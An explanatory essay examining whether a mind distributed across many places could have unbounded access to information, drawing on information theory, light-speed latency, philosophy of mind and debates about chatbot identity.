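# Could an artificial mind spread over many places have unlimited access to information?

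## The claim and the argument for it

A distributed mind is one mind whose working parts run in different places and exchange signals. Some writers have imagined artificial minds of this kind as large as a planet, a galaxy or a family of universes. The claim is that such a mind, because it is spread so widely, could have unbounded access to information, meaning that there is no finite limit on how much information it could access. This is a very strong claim, though weaker than a claim of omniscience, which is knowledge of every truth.

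Ordinary software makes the claim look plausible. A company that offers a chatbot runs the same model as many instances at once (an instance is one physical running of a program, at a definite place and time), and users in Lagos and Lima may feel that they are talking to one thing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on machines more capable than large groups of people, allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Some people go further and describe a machine that knows everything. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded a church of artificial intelligence, spoke in November 2023 of "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything", according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*,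 compares the attributes of a superintelligence with those of a deity, matching access to information with omniscience and presence on every network with omnipresence. Uyar is writing about how people would see such a system, and he expects them to see it as all-knowing whether or not it is.

Being spread out and being well informed are separate properties. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) reproduces a catalogue of imaginable minds that lists a mind spread over a large physical distance separately from a mind in communication with all known facts. The catalogue describes the spread-out mind as very slow.

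### From the World Brain to the global brain

In the essays and lectures of *World Brain* (1938), available on Project Gutenberg Australia, H. G. Wells described a mind that need not be in any one place. He wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia that used microfilm to join an index of all human knowledge to photographs of the documents themselves, which a student anywhere could view on a screen. In *Harper's Magazine* in April 1937 he called this an "all-human cerebrum" and wrote that exact duplicates of it could be kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa. The duplicates were for safety, since a bomb that destroyed one would leave the others intact.

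In a lecture to an American audience later that year, Wells instead described a network of offices in constant correspondence with every university and statistical bureau, which would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically". Duplicates and a network are different ways of being in many places, but he moved between them without remark. In both cases he promised the reader the whole of human memory, which is enormous but finite and includes only what somebody has already recorded.

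In 2009 Kevin Kelly applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *A New Kind of Mind*. He argued that an AI's ubiquity would matter more than its cleverness or variety. He valued ubiquity at "80 IQ points", borrowing the computer scientist Alan Kay's quip about perspective. He expected the first real AI to arise on the web, planetary in size and loosely connected. Any device that touched it would share its intelligence and add to it, and it would be hard to say where it was. He thought an AI off the network could not learn as fast or as broadly as one connected to six billion human minds and hundreds of exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes). He was arguing for a large advantage, and his figures are finite.

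The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the closest published claim in *Return to Eden?* (2014), which argues that people and their computers are growing into a global brain with a "pragmatic version" of the divine attributes. In the abstract, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, omniscience means only knowing everything needed to solve our problems, and omnipresence means being available anywhere at any time. A finite library with the right contents might meet that standard. The philosopher Susan Schneider likewise thinks that a superintelligence may be scattered in space and time, but her Global Brain Argument, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), concludes only that people wired into such a system become part of it.

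### What "not located", "access" and "unbounded" can mean

An imagined mind with stations on Earth and Mars helps to keep the senses apart. A radio link joins the stations, and each has computers, a store of old records and some weather instruments.

"Not located" may mean that the mind has parts in many places. Suppose the Earth station does the planning and the Mars station interprets the camera images, so that neither could manage alone. This is a distributed mind in the strict sense. It resembles the global brain described in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, where knowledge is spread across all the components and nobody is in control.

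"Spread over many places" may also mean that there are copies in many places. Each planet then holds the complete program with its complete memory. Each copy has a definite location, but "the mind", spoken of in the singular, does not. Software is easy to copy, and Genewein and colleagues list copying, including the copying of memories, among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. But a second copy of an archive adds no information to the first. A copy on Mars adds information only when it observes something that the copy on Earth has not, and from then on the two are no longer exact copies.

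In the third, more abstract sense, the mind is a program considered as a pattern apart from any machine. Such a pattern arguably has no location, just as the number seven has none. But it also has no instruments, so information about the world can reach only particular instances of the program. When the wind rises on Mars, for example, it moves an instrument at the Mars station, and an instance has to receive the reading. The term "non-localised mind" covers distributed, copied and abstract minds.

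"Access" here means being able to get a piece of information and use it in reasoning or action within a stated time. Looser talk runs four things together:

- Sensing: the barometer on Mars registers a drop in pressure.
- Retrieving: the Earth station reads last year's Martian pressures back from its store.
- Inferring: the mind computes from the planet's orbit and rotation when the sun will rise over the Mars station tomorrow, without waiting to look.
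- Knowing: the mind holds, correctly and on good grounds, that a dust storm is coming, and folds the solar panels because of it.

Any of the first three can occur on a large scale while the mind knows rather little. A reading can sit in an instrument's memory for weeks without any other part of the mind using it, and an archive is of little use without an index. For this reason, Wells wanted a permanent staff to sort, summarise and compare what came in, since a collection of microfilm would not work as a brain on its own.

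Defining "unbounded" information requires a unit. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a fair coin fell. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so a barometer that distinguishes 1,024 equally likely pressure levels provides 10 bits per reading. If it takes one reading a second, each independent of the last, it provides 864,000 bits a day. If the N possibilities have unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is less than log₂ N. For example, if a dust storm strikes on one day in a hundred, a daily report of "storm" or "no storm" carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the mind could nearly always have guessed it.

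Unlimited access might only mean a long lead over every rival. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. The commenter adds that this AI still would not be omniscient. Its access to information would not be unlimited either, since every number in the description is finite.

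A stronger meaning of "unlimited" is that there is no finite limit. If the Mars barometer ran forever and its store grew to match, the record would eventually pass any given number of bits, although it would be finite on every single day. The strongest meaning is access to everything. Even the endless record falls short of that, because it contains nothing about the weather on Venus, just as the endless sequence of even numbers contains no odd ones. Because "unlimited" can have either meaning, it is easy to slip without noticing from a barometer that never stops to a mind that misses nothing.

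### Five premises

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole argument. The reconstruction below combines claims held by different people, several of whom reject its conclusion.

1. A mind is a process that need not run in one place or at one time.
2. Where a part of it runs, it has access to the information there.
3. What a part has access to, the whole has access to.
4. Nothing limits how many places and times the parts can occupy, or how much they can store.
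5. What the mind does not observe, it can work out.

Therefore the mind's access to information is unbounded.

Premise 1 allows the mind to spread over many places. By premises 2 and 3, the mind gets information from the places it occupies. If its parts have access to the sets of facts A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, the whole has access to at least their union, A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ. Premise 4 allows the number of parts and the size of each set to grow without limit. Premise 5 covers the facts about places where no part has been.

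Genewein and colleagues provide most of the support that the engineering side of premise 1 needs. A digital mind could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, or move only some of its parts and so run across several machines. Operators could also pause it and resume it later, which is why the premise mentions times as well as places. For example, a mind could be switched off for a long voyage and resume with its memory intact.

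Premise 2 is too obvious to need support on the weakest reading of "access". But a part of a mind gets only what its sensors deliver, which is a small part of "the information there". The barometer, for example, outputs 10 bits a second about the air, and nobody is tracking the air's molecules.

Kelly comes close to premise 3 when he writes that devices share in the intelligence of the network they connect to. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible future in which large collectives of similar agents share knowledge continuously over great distances. They say agents can pool even the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings if they are alike, but that a record of what someone else did and saw is sometimes not enough to learn how to act.

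Premise 4 has the fewest defenders. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. For the sake of argument, they grant it any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, but still assume it must obey the laws of physics. Genewein and colleagues write more bluntly that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, partly because of the speed of light and a limit on how much information a finite region with finite energy can contain.

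Premise 5 resembles an older claim by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He wrote in 1814 that nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and could analyse it all. Heninger and Johnson quote the passage to answer it. Even if Laplace was right, his claim is not enough to support premise 5. His intelligence works out the rest of history from the complete state of the world at one instant, whereas the mind in the argument starts with only what its parts have seen and must work out the rest of the present as well.

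The argument also has two logical gaps. First, new places must contain new information, but no premise guarantees this. A thousand barometers in one room give the mind hardly more information than one does. Second, premise 4 can be read to mean that for every number N, some possible mind has access to more than N bits. It does not follow that a single mind has access to more than N bits for every N, just as the lack of a largest whole number does not make any whole number infinite. Reaching that conclusion requires assuming that the mind is already infinite or that it keeps growing forever. If it keeps growing, the amount of information it can access depends on how long it has been growing.

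### The past light cone

The premises leave out how quickly information has to arrive. Signals travel no faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. The past light cone of a place and time is the set of events from which a signal could have reached it. An event at distance d that happened a time Δt earlier is in the cone if d ≤ cΔt, where c is the speed of light. The cone widens into the past, reaching about 300,000 kilometres for events one second earlier and about 1.08 billion kilometres for events an hour earlier.

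The latency between Earth and Mars, the time a signal takes to arrive, varies from about 3 to about 22 minutes as the planets orbit the sun. When Mars is 216 million kilometres away, it is 12 minutes. Suppose that on such a day a gust breaks a mast at the Mars station at 12:00, and the Mars part of the mind registers the damage at once. At 12:05 the break is inside the Mars station's past light cone but outside the Earth station's, so no signal from it can have reached Earth. Neither greater intelligence on Earth nor a better radio could bring the news there before 12:12. If the Earth part then asks which way the mast fell, the earliest it can receive an answer is 12:36.

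An event's being inside the cone makes access to information about it possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the wind at that same spot on a given afternoon in 1850 is well inside Earth's past light cone today, but no instrument there recorded it.

At 12:05 the Mars part of the mind knows that the mast is down, so by premise 3 the whole mind knows it. Yet if the Earth part has to decide at 12:06 whether to launch a repair craft, it decides without that information. The definition of access requires use within a stated time, so whether the mind has access depends on where it needs the information and how long it can wait. Both stations can act on the news within half an hour, but only the Mars station can act within ten minutes.

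## Whether a mind has to be in one place

According to Premise 1, a mind is a process that need not run in one place or at one time. The main philosophical support for this is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. For example, a state is the belief that it is raining if wet windows and weather reports tend to cause it, and if it makes someone who wants to stay dry pick up an umbrella. This definition doesn't require neurons or a single location, so silicon could in principle do the job, and so could parts in different places. If one part of a machine detects rain in Oslo and another opens an umbrella in Bergen, the state linking them does the same job, provided the signals arrive in time.

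Some critics think this freedom counts against the view. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China acting as a brain, with each person doing the job of one neuron and communicating by two-way radio. He found it hard to believe that the nation would feel anything. But his objection is mainly about experience, while access only requires getting information and using it in reasoning or action. Block's radio network could do that whether or not it felt anything, so someone who rejects functionalism about pain can still accept premise 1 in the form the argument needs.

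### A brain in Houston and a body in Tulsa

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), the Pentagon asks the narrator to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead gives off radiation that harms brains but no other tissue, so surgeons move his brain to a vat in Houston and replace each severed nerve with a pair of radio transceivers. He stands in front of the vat, looks at his own brain and wonders where he is.

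Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?" tells of a man whose brain is kept in a vat and controls his body by radio. He can't be wherever his body is, because if two people swapped brains, each would go with the brain. Saying he is in the vat seems wrong too, since he is plainly outside it. Nor can he be wherever he thinks he is, because then he could never be lost. On the way to Tulsa he decides that he is in two places, like someone with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island, and the question now matters less to him.

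In Dennett's story, the radio links between the narrator's brain and body fail one at a time while his body is underground. He loses his hearing, his voice, his right hand and his sight, and then everything else. His body is still alive in the tunnel, but he no longer receives any information from it. His access to the tunnel depended on the radio links. On a strong reading of premise 2, which grants a mind access to the information wherever a part of it runs, he should still have some access after they fail. The story shows that one can describe a mind in two places without contradiction, but not that surgery to separate a brain from its body would work. Dennett also exaggerates one side effect, a lag that spoils the narrator's aim when his brain and body are a few miles apart (radio crosses five miles in under thirty microseconds).

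In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that ordinary objects can already be parts of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. They require, among other conditions, that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it.

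Schneider reviews the dispute that followed. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a notebook's contents reach the brain only through the senses, without the close integration that parts of a brain have with one another. In a 2009 letter, Clark replied to a critical review of his book *Supersizing the Mind* by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He described Diva, an imaginary woman whose brain damage leaves her unable to do division until doctors give her a chip that restores the ability. If the chip is part of her mind, then what it is made of doesn't matter. Schneider adds that the chip could sit outside her head if it had an equally rich wireless connection. Schneider considers such implants a fairly clear case of extended cognition and laptops a doubtful one.

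"The Extended Mind" supports premise 1 but does little to establish the claim of unbounded access. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he can already get at what is in it, but a library on another continent that took him a week to consult would not count. Easy access is a condition for counting something as part of the mind, so calling a distant archive part of the mind cannot show that the mind has access to it.

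### Schneider's global brain

The Global Brain Argument applies the idea of a scattered mind to the internet. Schneider gives it four premises:

- The hyperintelligence premise: AI keeps improving until one or more systems are "hyperintelligent". Such a system is either a superintelligence, which outdoes people at everything, or a savant, which far outdoes them at some things and has serious deficits in others.
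- The global brain premise: at least one of these systems has an integrated presence across the internet and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. It is also a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts adjust to one another and to events without complete central control, as in an economy.
- The nodes premise: people join the system as two-way nodes, which supply information and receive feedback. They might do so through brain implants, but phones are enough.
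- The linking premise: if all of that happens, these people become part of a global brain.

Schneider concludes that they do become part of one. She thinks the hyperintelligence premise is already true, because chatbots can write ten pages in seconds but also make things up. She also accepts the nodes premise, since social media platforms collect data from their users and shape what those users see next. She is less certain about the global brain premise, because a system of this kind could have hidden capacities, and governments may run "shadow megasystems" that draw on the public ones and that outsiders can't inspect. In a paper completed in January 2025, she claims only that this premise, if not yet true, will become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

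Suppose a mind can be spread over many places. One system would then have working parts on every continent, as premise 1 requires, but those parts may still supply only limited information. Schneider's examples of one-way nodes are a humidity detector and a camera that watches a beach, which would give the system the humidity at one spot and a view of one beach. Her definition of a global brain requires only that it draw on "a significant amount of internet content", which is finite. She also expects that even specialists will struggle to say where such a network begins and ends, because a single app can serve several networks at once.

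### One model, many conversations

Present chatbots raise a smaller version of that problem. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps of a single conversation. He concludes that the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion, since only the text of the conversation lasts from step to step. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the companion exists in the exchange between the user and however many models take part. They compare it to a "glider" in the Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid although no square of the grid moves. On their view, the companion's beliefs are real if attributing them predicts the conversation better than any description of the hardware could. They defend this view as plausible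 but leave open whether the theory of mind behind it is true.

Birch and his critics disagree about whether anybody is there, but they agree that the record of the conversation is what links Vancouver to Virginia. The same record is central to Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, who concludes that users talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the candidates that Chalmers considers:

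- The model is an abstract object and computes nothing until some machine runs it.
- A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model. But one machine serves many users, and a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing.
- A virtual instance is one running of the model for one conversation, on whatever hardware. But the company may switch models partway through.
- A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before.

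Chalmers prefers to think of the thing users talk to as a thread. According to *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, he compares it to an online shopping cart, because the shopper has a single cart even though machines around the world run it.

Others divide minds more finely. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends identifying the mind with the virtual instance even when the model changes during a conversation, so one conversation can involve several minds. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a version of that view based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Attention carries organised information forward from token to token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a change of model breaks this continuity. Congdon expects that an operator could alternate two companies' models token by token and still get coherent text, so he thinks that threads, if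 they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens.

The choice between these views matters less for access to information than it seems. Each instance in a thread gets the conversation so far and the information stored in the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If the conversation can hold a million tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries at most 1,000,000 × log₂ 100,000 bits, which is about 16.6 million bits, or two megabytes. The model computes its internal states from the conversation and the weights, so those states add no further information. The weights contain far more than two megabytes, but they are the same in every conversation with the model.

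One could instead treat all the simultaneous conversations as a single mind. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, recalls the film *Her*, in which an AI called Samantha tells the man who loves her that she is holding 8,316 other conversations and is in love with hundreds of other people. Samantha can count them because some part of her keeps track of all the conversations. The chatbots Shanahan describes have no such part, and their simultaneous instances cannot access one another's memories. He deliberately leaves out systems whose memory persists between conversations. Such memory lets one instance benefit from another's conversation, but it works through a store that one instance writes to and another reads.

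*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Suppose a user in Lagos tells one instance that the airport road has flooded. A minute later, a user in Lima whose sister is about to land in Lagos asks another instance whether the road is open. If the company has no channel between the two conversations, the second instance can give the right answer only by luck. Calling the two instances one agent wouldn't change that. The bundle test even gives some reason to count them separately, since one has a belief about the road that the other lacks.

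### The agent as a computation

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, offers a bolder sense in which an AI could be in many places. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) develops a related idea for an AI with source code S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. Any program that runs S on X returns the same Y, so the AI chooses for all those programs at once when it chooses Y.

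Dai treats the physical universe as one such program, with S somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program its universe is, so it considers a list of candidates whose histories are E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. For each possible Y, it estimates the probability P_Y of every combination of histories. It then returns the output Y* with the highest expected utility:

Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, E₃, …) × U(E₁, E₂, E₃, …)

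Here U measures how much the AI values a combination of histories. Suppose instances of S on Earth, on Mars and in a distant galaxy all receive the same X. They will all act alike, and the AI can account for this when it chooses, even though no signal passes between them. Dai suggests assuming by default a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists, where S could have instances in infinitely many universes.

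An AI can choose for many places without receiving information from them. One of Dai's examples, meant to show that the theory reproduces ordinary learning from evidence, also illustrates this. Balls are drawn from an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and its only input is the list of colours so far. There are 252 equally likely colour orders, and S runs in every one of them. At the start, its input is an empty list in all 252, so its best answer in each is 1/2.

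In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and the AI's probability for red falls to 4/9 and then to 3/8. The fifth red ball is the seventh to come out, and only then can the AI be certain that the remaining three are white. Dai scores each prediction by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to the colour that appeared, and the scores add up to −log₂ 252, or about −7.977. Picking out one order from 252 takes 7.977 bits, and the AI had to get all of them from the balls, even though it had instances in all 252 orders.

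Spreading a mind over more places can increase what each instance has to find out. If identical instances with identical inputs run in 1,024 places, and an instance is equally likely to be in any of them, it needs another 10 bits to learn which place it is in.

A later form of the theory makes better use of differences between instances. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the AI first chooses a complete rule that assigns an output to every possible input, without looking at any input. Each instance then applies the rule to the input it actually gets. For the mind with stations on Earth and Mars, the rule might tell the Mars station to shut down its wind turbine if the mast breaks, and the Earth station could work out that instruction without a message from Mars. The two stations could coordinate quite elaborate plans this way. But the Earth station can't tell from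 the rule whether the mast has broken, because only the Mars station's input contains that news.

### What copies add

Later in Dennett's story, the narrator learns that technicians had built a computer duplicate of his brain before his mission. They called it Hubert and fed it every signal that the brain received, and for weeks the outputs of the two matched exactly. The narrator, who now has a new body, can use a switch to pass control of it between the brain and Hubert, and he notices no difference. Dennett remarks that matching outputs didn't prove that the technicians had copied the brain's structure. Hubert gave the narrator a spare brain but no new information about the world, because it received the same signals as the original.

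The argument is general. Write H(X) for the average number of bits in an input X, and Mᵢ for what instance i holds. If n instances start alike and run the same deterministic program on the same input, then what one of them holds settles what all the others hold:

H(M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ) = H(M₁) ≤ H(X)

A million identical instances that receive the same input hold no more information than one does. If their inputs are independent, the total can rise as high as the sum of the inputs' entropies, H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ), but no single instance holds all of it. For example, two independent barometers, one on Earth and one on Mars, that each produce 10 bits a second together produce 20 bits a second. The Earth station still receives only 10 bits a second until Mars sends a message, and a message of b bits can add at most b bits to what the Earth station holds.

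Two instances of a language model with the same prompt soon diverge, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but this randomness adds no information about the world. A stronger objection is that copies can divide up work. A thousand instances could each check a different part of a long calculation and finish much sooner than one could, which would give a mind with a deadline access to more information. But each instance then needs a different instruction about which part to check, and it has to send its result back.

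The copies in Dennett's story eventually diverge. A tiny difference between the two brains grows until one of them is helplessly watching the body do things it didn't intend. This goes on for two weeks, and the brain in control doesn't know the other exists. By then each has thoughts the other lacks. They share a body and every sensory signal, but no link connects them, so neither gains anything from the other's thoughts until the narrator throws the switch.

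Premise 2 therefore holds only for the part of the mind that is where the information is, and the other parts have to wait for a signal.

### A million years of readings

Premise 1 allows a mind to have parts at many times as well as in many places. A language model is an example, because it produces each token in a separate computation. Shanahan notes that an operator could suspend a model between two tokens for any length of time without changing what it eventually wrote. A cook can't stop like that, because the pan would boil over, and the same would happen if a suspended model were running the kitchen. The pause leaves the model's output unchanged because no information about the pause reaches the model. For the model to learn afterwards what happened to the pan, something else must have recorded it.

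A mind that never paused would be limited by its storage instead. If the Mars barometer, which produces 864,000 bits a day, ran for a million years, its complete record would come to about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 39 terabytes, which would fit on a few present-day hard disks. A mind with only one terabyte of storage could keep roughly the last 25,000 years of readings in full detail and would have to overwrite the rest.

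However much storage it has, the mind receives its readings in order. In the year 500,000 it has at most half of the record. The part of it that will run in the year 600,000 can't send anything back. Information also moves only forward in Chalmers's threads, since each instance inherits the conversation from the one before it and nothing from the one after. A mind spread over a million years has access to all the information from that period only at the end, and only if it has kept everything.

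### Being everywhere and knowing everything

The idea that a being present everywhere would know everything is much older than computers. In the Book of Jeremiah, God asks whether anyone can hide where he will not see them, and whether he does not fill heaven and earth. Uyar pairs the same two attributes when comparing superintelligence with a deity. Whether being everywhere would mean knowing everything depends on what it means to be present in a place.

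In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in the *Summa Theologiae* that God is in all things by power, because all things are subject to him, by presence, because he sees all things, and by essence, because he causes them to exist. In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), the philosopher Richard Swinburne explained that a God without a body could be everywhere in the sense that he can act directly on any part of the universe and knows what is happening in every part without instruments or inference.

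Both accounts make knowledge part of what presence means, so a being that is present everywhere knows what happens everywhere by definition. Presence in this sense can't explain how the being comes to know anything. Aquinas's explanation was that God knows things because he makes them, as a craftsman knows his own work. He also held that God, being outside time, sees past, present and future together, whereas a running program gets its data over time.

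If being present in a place only means occupying it, presence doesn't imply knowledge of the place. Air fills a room without knowing what is in it. A company with a data centre in every country would be present in all of them in this sense, but it would still have to install a thermometer in a server room to find out how warm it was.

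## How far apart the parts of one mind can be

When a part of a mind has to wait for information from somewhere else, the cost of waiting depends on how fast the mind thinks. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to a mind that spends a minute on each thought, but a mind that takes a microsecond per thought could have had 100,000 of them in the meantime. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, expressed this as a ratio:

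S = length / (signal speed × time of one processing step)

Latency is length divided by signal speed, so S is the number of steps one part can take while a signal crosses the whole mind. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. For a microprocessor in 1999, S was between 0.01 and 0.001, so the chip lost very little time to signal delays.

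Sandberg gave S a value of about 3 for the internet, which fits a distance of 1,000 kilometres, signals at the speed of light and a step of one millisecond. But he also put the delays between continents at hundreds of milliseconds. With the same step, a delay of 200 milliseconds makes S equal to 200, so the internet was much less like a brain than the figure of 3 suggests.

A large S matters more for some tasks than for others. Sandberg notes that people will accept an e-mail that arrives a minute late, but not a frame of video. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. He therefore estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before delays began to slow it down.

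### From a basketball to a galaxy

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg derived a size limit for a spherical computer of radius R. A signal between opposite sides travels a distance of 2R, which takes at least 2R/c. If the signal has to arrive within one processing step of length t, then 2R/c < t, and so

R < ct/2

If one side has to send a request and get an answer within the step, the limit halves to ct/4. These limits apply to the two points furthest apart. The average time between two points chosen at random in the sphere is 36R/(35c), so a designer who needed only the average time to fit within the step could make the radius nearly twice as large.

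Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if a signal must cross a computer in a single nanosecond step, the computer can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, slightly larger than a basketball's. A computer with the radius of a small planet, 6,000 kilometres, would need at least 0.04 seconds per step, which limits it to 25 steps a second, while present chips take billions.

The same rule gives the pace of larger minds. When Mars is 12 minutes away by radio, a mind with stations on Earth and Mars can take five steps an hour that involve both. A mind that filled a galaxy 100,000 light years across would need 100,000 years for each step, and 200,000 years for a question and its answer. If it had existed since the universe began about 13.8 billion years ago, it would have had time for about 69,000 such round trips. That is about as much joint thought as a person has in just under two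 hours, if a person takes a tenth of a second to act as a whole.

### Faster thought and smaller minds

Faster hardware makes the problem worse. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes a hypothetical mind built like a brain but running on electronics a million times faster. It would experience a year about every thirty seconds, and light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, about as fast as a jet airliner. The table applies the same reasoning to other speeds, starting from Sandberg's 30,000 kilometres and the 12-minute delay to Mars.

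| Speed of thought compared with a human | Distance light travels in one subjective second | Largest extent of a human-like mind | Subjective wait for a signal from Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 300,000 km | 30,000 km | 12 minutes |
| A thousand times faster | 300 km | 30 km | 8 days |
| A million times faster | 300 m | 30 m | 23 years |
| A billion times faster | 30 cm | 3 cm | 23,000 years |

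Cannell wrote that light would cover 300 centimetres per subjective second for a mind sped up a billion-fold. The correct distance is 30 centimetres, which allows only a smaller mind and so strengthens his conclusion that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer.

Cannell also points out that bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, shrinks along with distance. To a mind running a million times faster than a person, a link that carries a gigabyte a second would seem to carry a kilobyte a second. He suggests that such a mind would have to copy most of the internet into nearby storage. The copy would give it quick access to a great deal of information, but only to what was on the internet when the copy was made.

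A mind could keep S small over any distance by thinking more slowly. One commenter on Cannell's post observes that a digital traveller to another star could likewise slow its thinking until the trip seemed acceptably short. But slowing down doesn't make information arrive any sooner. If the mind with stations on Earth and Mars slows down a thousandfold, the news of a broken mast still takes 12 minutes to reach Earth, and the Earth station gets less thinking done before it has to decide what to do.

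### One mind or many

The engineer Keith Henson, who took part in early discussions of planet-sized computers, came to doubt that they could be minds. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he argues that a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. Most of his essay is about societies of uploaded people, whose minds run as software. If they think a million times faster than we do and tolerate conversational pauses that feel two seconds long to them, they must live within 300 metres of one another. He estimates that 28 million of them could fit on the surface of a sphere that size, deep in the ocean where water could cool it. If they thought ten times faster still, the population would shrink by a factor of 100.

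People thinking a million times faster would wait about 63 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, because the round trip takes about 2,000 seconds. Henson's figure of 2,169 years is wrong. A reader of his essay replies that a fast thinker could spend the wait on a thousand other projects, just as Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years until his ship returned. This is a fair answer to the worry about boredom, but people who spend decades on other projects will have changed by the time the reply comes.

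That is Cannell's main concern. He divides the delay in communication by the time a basic step of human thought takes, about a millisecond. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the ratio was over a billion, and groups produced new ideas and ways of speaking much faster than these could spread, so dialects became languages. Today a signal takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to go around the world, so the ratio is in the hundreds, and he thinks cultures are now converging. Speeding up thought a million times would bring back the conditions that existed before the telegraph. If the parts of a mind can learn and change on their own, they might diverge in the same way.

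Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, calls the problem a constraint on locality. The distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond as a whole. Distant sensors that only send back data don't slow its internal thinking, though the data arrives late. An agent could partly get around this limit by placing copies of itself in distant places beforehand, so that each could respond to local events and predict what the others would do. But the copies would still need to agree on what had happened, and theorems about distributed systems show that there are limits to how quickly they can be sure they agree. Takahashi concludes that an agent can't keep gaining on its rivals indefinitely by adding copies.

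These objections concern a mind's unity and speed, not how much stored information it can draw on. Cannell allows that a compact mind could keep a larger store of knowledge elsewhere and reach it after a delay. Someone who defends unbounded access could therefore propose a compact mind with a galaxy-sized archive instead of a galaxy-sized mind, though it might wait up to 200,000 years for an answer from the far side.

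### Fast parts under slow ones

Sandberg answered the objection that such a mind would lack unity by pointing to the brain, which is also slow as a whole. Its low-level systems handle most perception and action quickly. Slower high-level systems, made up of many low-level ones, step in when something needs adjusting. The conscious mind then attributes to itself actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before it became aware of them. He conjectured that a mind with more levels could be much larger, with longer internal delays, and still experience itself as one thing acting in the present.

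The mind need not have many levels. In the brain, the whole acts about a hundred times more slowly than a single neuron. Suppose that each level of an artificial mind is a hundred times slower than the one below it, and that the lowest level takes nanosecond steps. With six levels above the lowest, the top level's step lasts 1,000 seconds, long enough for a signal to arrive from Mars when it is 12 light-minutes away. With eleven, it lasts about 300,000 years, long enough for a signal to cross the galaxy and return. It is less clear whether the top levels would have anything useful to do. One that takes 200,000 years to consult its parts can settle long-term policy, but it is too slow for decisions such as which way to turn a solar panel.

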